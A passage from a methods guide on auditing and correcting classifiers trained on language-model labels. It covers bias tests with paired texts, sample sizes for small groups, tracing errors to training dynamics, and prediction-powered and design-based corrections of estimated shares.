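The first check should also compare how often the student uses each label with how often people do. *Not in My Backyard* made this comparison for six language models on 1,698 gold-labelled texts about homelessness. All six overused the label for opposition to local housing, GPT-4.1 by 4.0 percentage points and Qwen2.5-7B by 27.4. Texts that several models wrongly gave this label were more likely to mention housing or contain a question mark than texts that were correctly rejected. Further paired texts could test for these cues, for example by using the same remark with and without a question.

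Researchers trained BERT-type students on GPT-4.1's labels, set their decision thresholds on half of the gold texts and tested them on the other half. The students assigned the label about as often as people did. But a matching total doesn't mean the right texts got the label, since 20 false positives and 20 misses, for example, would cancel out.

Testing with paired texts takes fewer examples than comparing groups, because each message is compared with another version of itself. Suppose the student flags 18 of 200 messages only when they contain "Muslim" and 4 only when they contain "Christian". If the term made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. Running the same pairs through the teacher and the control helps to show where the bias came from. The builder should read the pairs before testing, because swapping a term in a message about Ramadan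 can produce nonsense. Testing for dialect bias requires a fluent speaker to rewrite each message in full.

### When a group is too small to compare

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 audit messages are in a regional dialect and 30 of those are harmless. The student flags 3 of the 30 (10%) and 40 of 800 harmless messages in standard English (5%). The dialect rate looks twice as high, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3.5% to 26%, so the true rate could be lower than the standard English rate or about five times as high. Even if the student had flagged none of the 30, the true dialect rate could be as high as 11%.

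To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, a builder needs roughly this many harmless messages from each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 5% and 10%, that is about 430 harmless dialect messages. If only 30 in every 1,000 messages are of this kind, a random sample would need more than 14,000 messages to include enough of them. Searching specifically for dialect messages, for example by region, and labelling those as an extra sample takes much less work.

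Rare classes have the same problem. If the student finds 7 of the 10 fraud reports in a test set, its true recall could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. *Not in My Backyard* left the label "racist" out of its comparison of label frequencies because only 5 of the 1,698 gold texts had that label.

More training runs can't make up for having too few test texts. If classifiers from five runs are all tested on the same 30 messages and show dialect gaps of 6, 1, 5, −2 and 5 points, the average gap is 3 points with a margin of error of about 4. That margin covers only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from testing on so few messages.

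### Tracing errors back to the training data

Once the audit has found a shared error, the student's behaviour during training can help to explain it. Lago and colleagues recorded the probability p_t that RoBERTa gave to each text's stored label at each of T points in training, and calculated three measures:

- Confidence is the average probability, (1/T) Σ_t p_t.
- Variability is the standard deviation of those probabilities.
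- Correctness is the share of the T points at which the stored label was the student's first choice.

Suppose the teacher wrongly labelled "How do I locate my card?" as "lost card", and the student gave that label probabilities of 0.60, 0.90, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Confidence is 0.89 and correctness is 100%, so the student learned the wrong label quickly and nothing else in the data contradicted it. For an isolated mistake, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and confidence would be 0.20.

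For each shared error, a builder can look up the most similar training texts and read their labels. Wrong labels with high confidence point to a repeated teacher mistake, which calls for a better class definition or prompt. If similar texts have conflicting labels and low confidence, relabelling them may be enough. If there are no similar texts, the teacher probably never wrote that kind of message. Lago and colleagues compared whole datasets and tried selecting training texts with the three measures, but they didn't test tracing individual errors this way.

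The selection results suggest that keeping only the texts a student finds easiest can lower its accuracy. RoBERTa-large was trained on a third of the movie reviews at a time. With human-written reviews, the third with the highest confidence gave an accuracy of 56.5%, against 54.2% for a random third. With generated reviews, the highest-confidence third averaged 26% across four teachers, against 33% for a random third and 39% for the third with the highest correctness. Some of the low scores look like failed runs, in which the student gave every review the same grade, so the exact averages mean little.

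Asking the teacher for ambiguous texts had no consistent effect on how hard the texts were to learn. Which texts were hard also depended on the student model, more so for generated texts than for human-written ones. Builders should therefore measure difficulty using the model they plan to deploy.

### Correcting an estimated share

Sometimes the classifier's output feeds an estimate, such as the share of posts on a forum that are hostile. If the classifier is biased, the estimate will be too, and classifying more posts won't correct it. Gold labels on a random sample of the posts make it possible to measure the bias and remove it from the estimate.

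Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard method. If f is the classifier's answer (1 for hostile, 0 otherwise) and Y is the gold label, the corrected share is:

(average of f over all posts) − (average of f − Y over the gold sample)

Suppose the student flags 18% of 100,000 posts as hostile. People label 500 of those posts, drawn at random, and find 65 hostile (13%), while the student flags 95 of the same 500 (19%). The student overestimates by 6 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected share for all 100,000 posts is 18% − 6% = 12%.

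The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N)

Here n is the size of the gold sample, N is the number of posts, and each σ² is a variance. If the student wrongly flags 40 of the 500 gold posts and misses 10, the corrected estimate has a margin of 2.7 points. The gold labels alone give an estimate of 13% with a margin of 2.9 points, so the student's 100,000 answers add little precision. If the student misclassified only 4% of posts, the margin of the corrected estimate would fall to about 1.8 points. If the student is poor enough, the corrected estimate is less precise than the estimate from the gold labels alone.

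*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the classifier, from none to full. In the example, the best weight is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 12.4% with a margin of 2.3 points.

The gold sample has to come from the posts the estimate covers, and the builder must not use it to train the student or set its threshold. The correction applies only to the total, not to the label on any single post, and comparing hostility between two communities requires gold labels from both.

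Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows some posts a higher chance of human review than others. A builder could have people read one in five dialect posts and one in a hundred of the rest. Each post gets a corrected value:

Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is a prediction of the gold label, based on the classifier's answer and other facts about the post. R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that a person labels it, which the builder must know. Suppose a harmless post has ĝ = 0.7 and π = 0.05. If nobody labels it, Ỹ is 0.7, and if someone does, Ỹ is 0.7 + 20 × (0 − 0.7) = −13.3. The average over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 13.3 = 0, which is the correct label. Averaging Ỹ over all posts therefore gives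 an unbiased estimate of the share of harmful posts, however biased the classifier is.

Egami and colleagues tested this with 100 gold labels per dataset and labels from Flan-UL2, an open language model. On toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, its estimate of the share was off by 34.8 points. The correction removed almost all of that bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 from using the gold labels alone. On misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3.

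The correction is needed even when the labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by the same group, a regression using labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on regressions with four datasets. On average, both did better than using the expert labels alone. The design-based method usually had the smaller error, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so 100 may be enough to estimate a simple share but not to run a regression.

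*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) instead estimates a language model's error rates from its repeated judgements of the same texts, in some cases without gold labels. This approach relies more on assumptions about how the model errs.

Both gold-sample methods assume the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for something like hostility. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second stage, in which an expert labels a random part of the human-labelled sample. The expert's labels correct the ordinary human labels, which then correct the classifier's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the ordinary labels were informative. The expert can concentrate on posts where the annotators disagree, but must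 also review some where they agree, because annotators can share a mistake.
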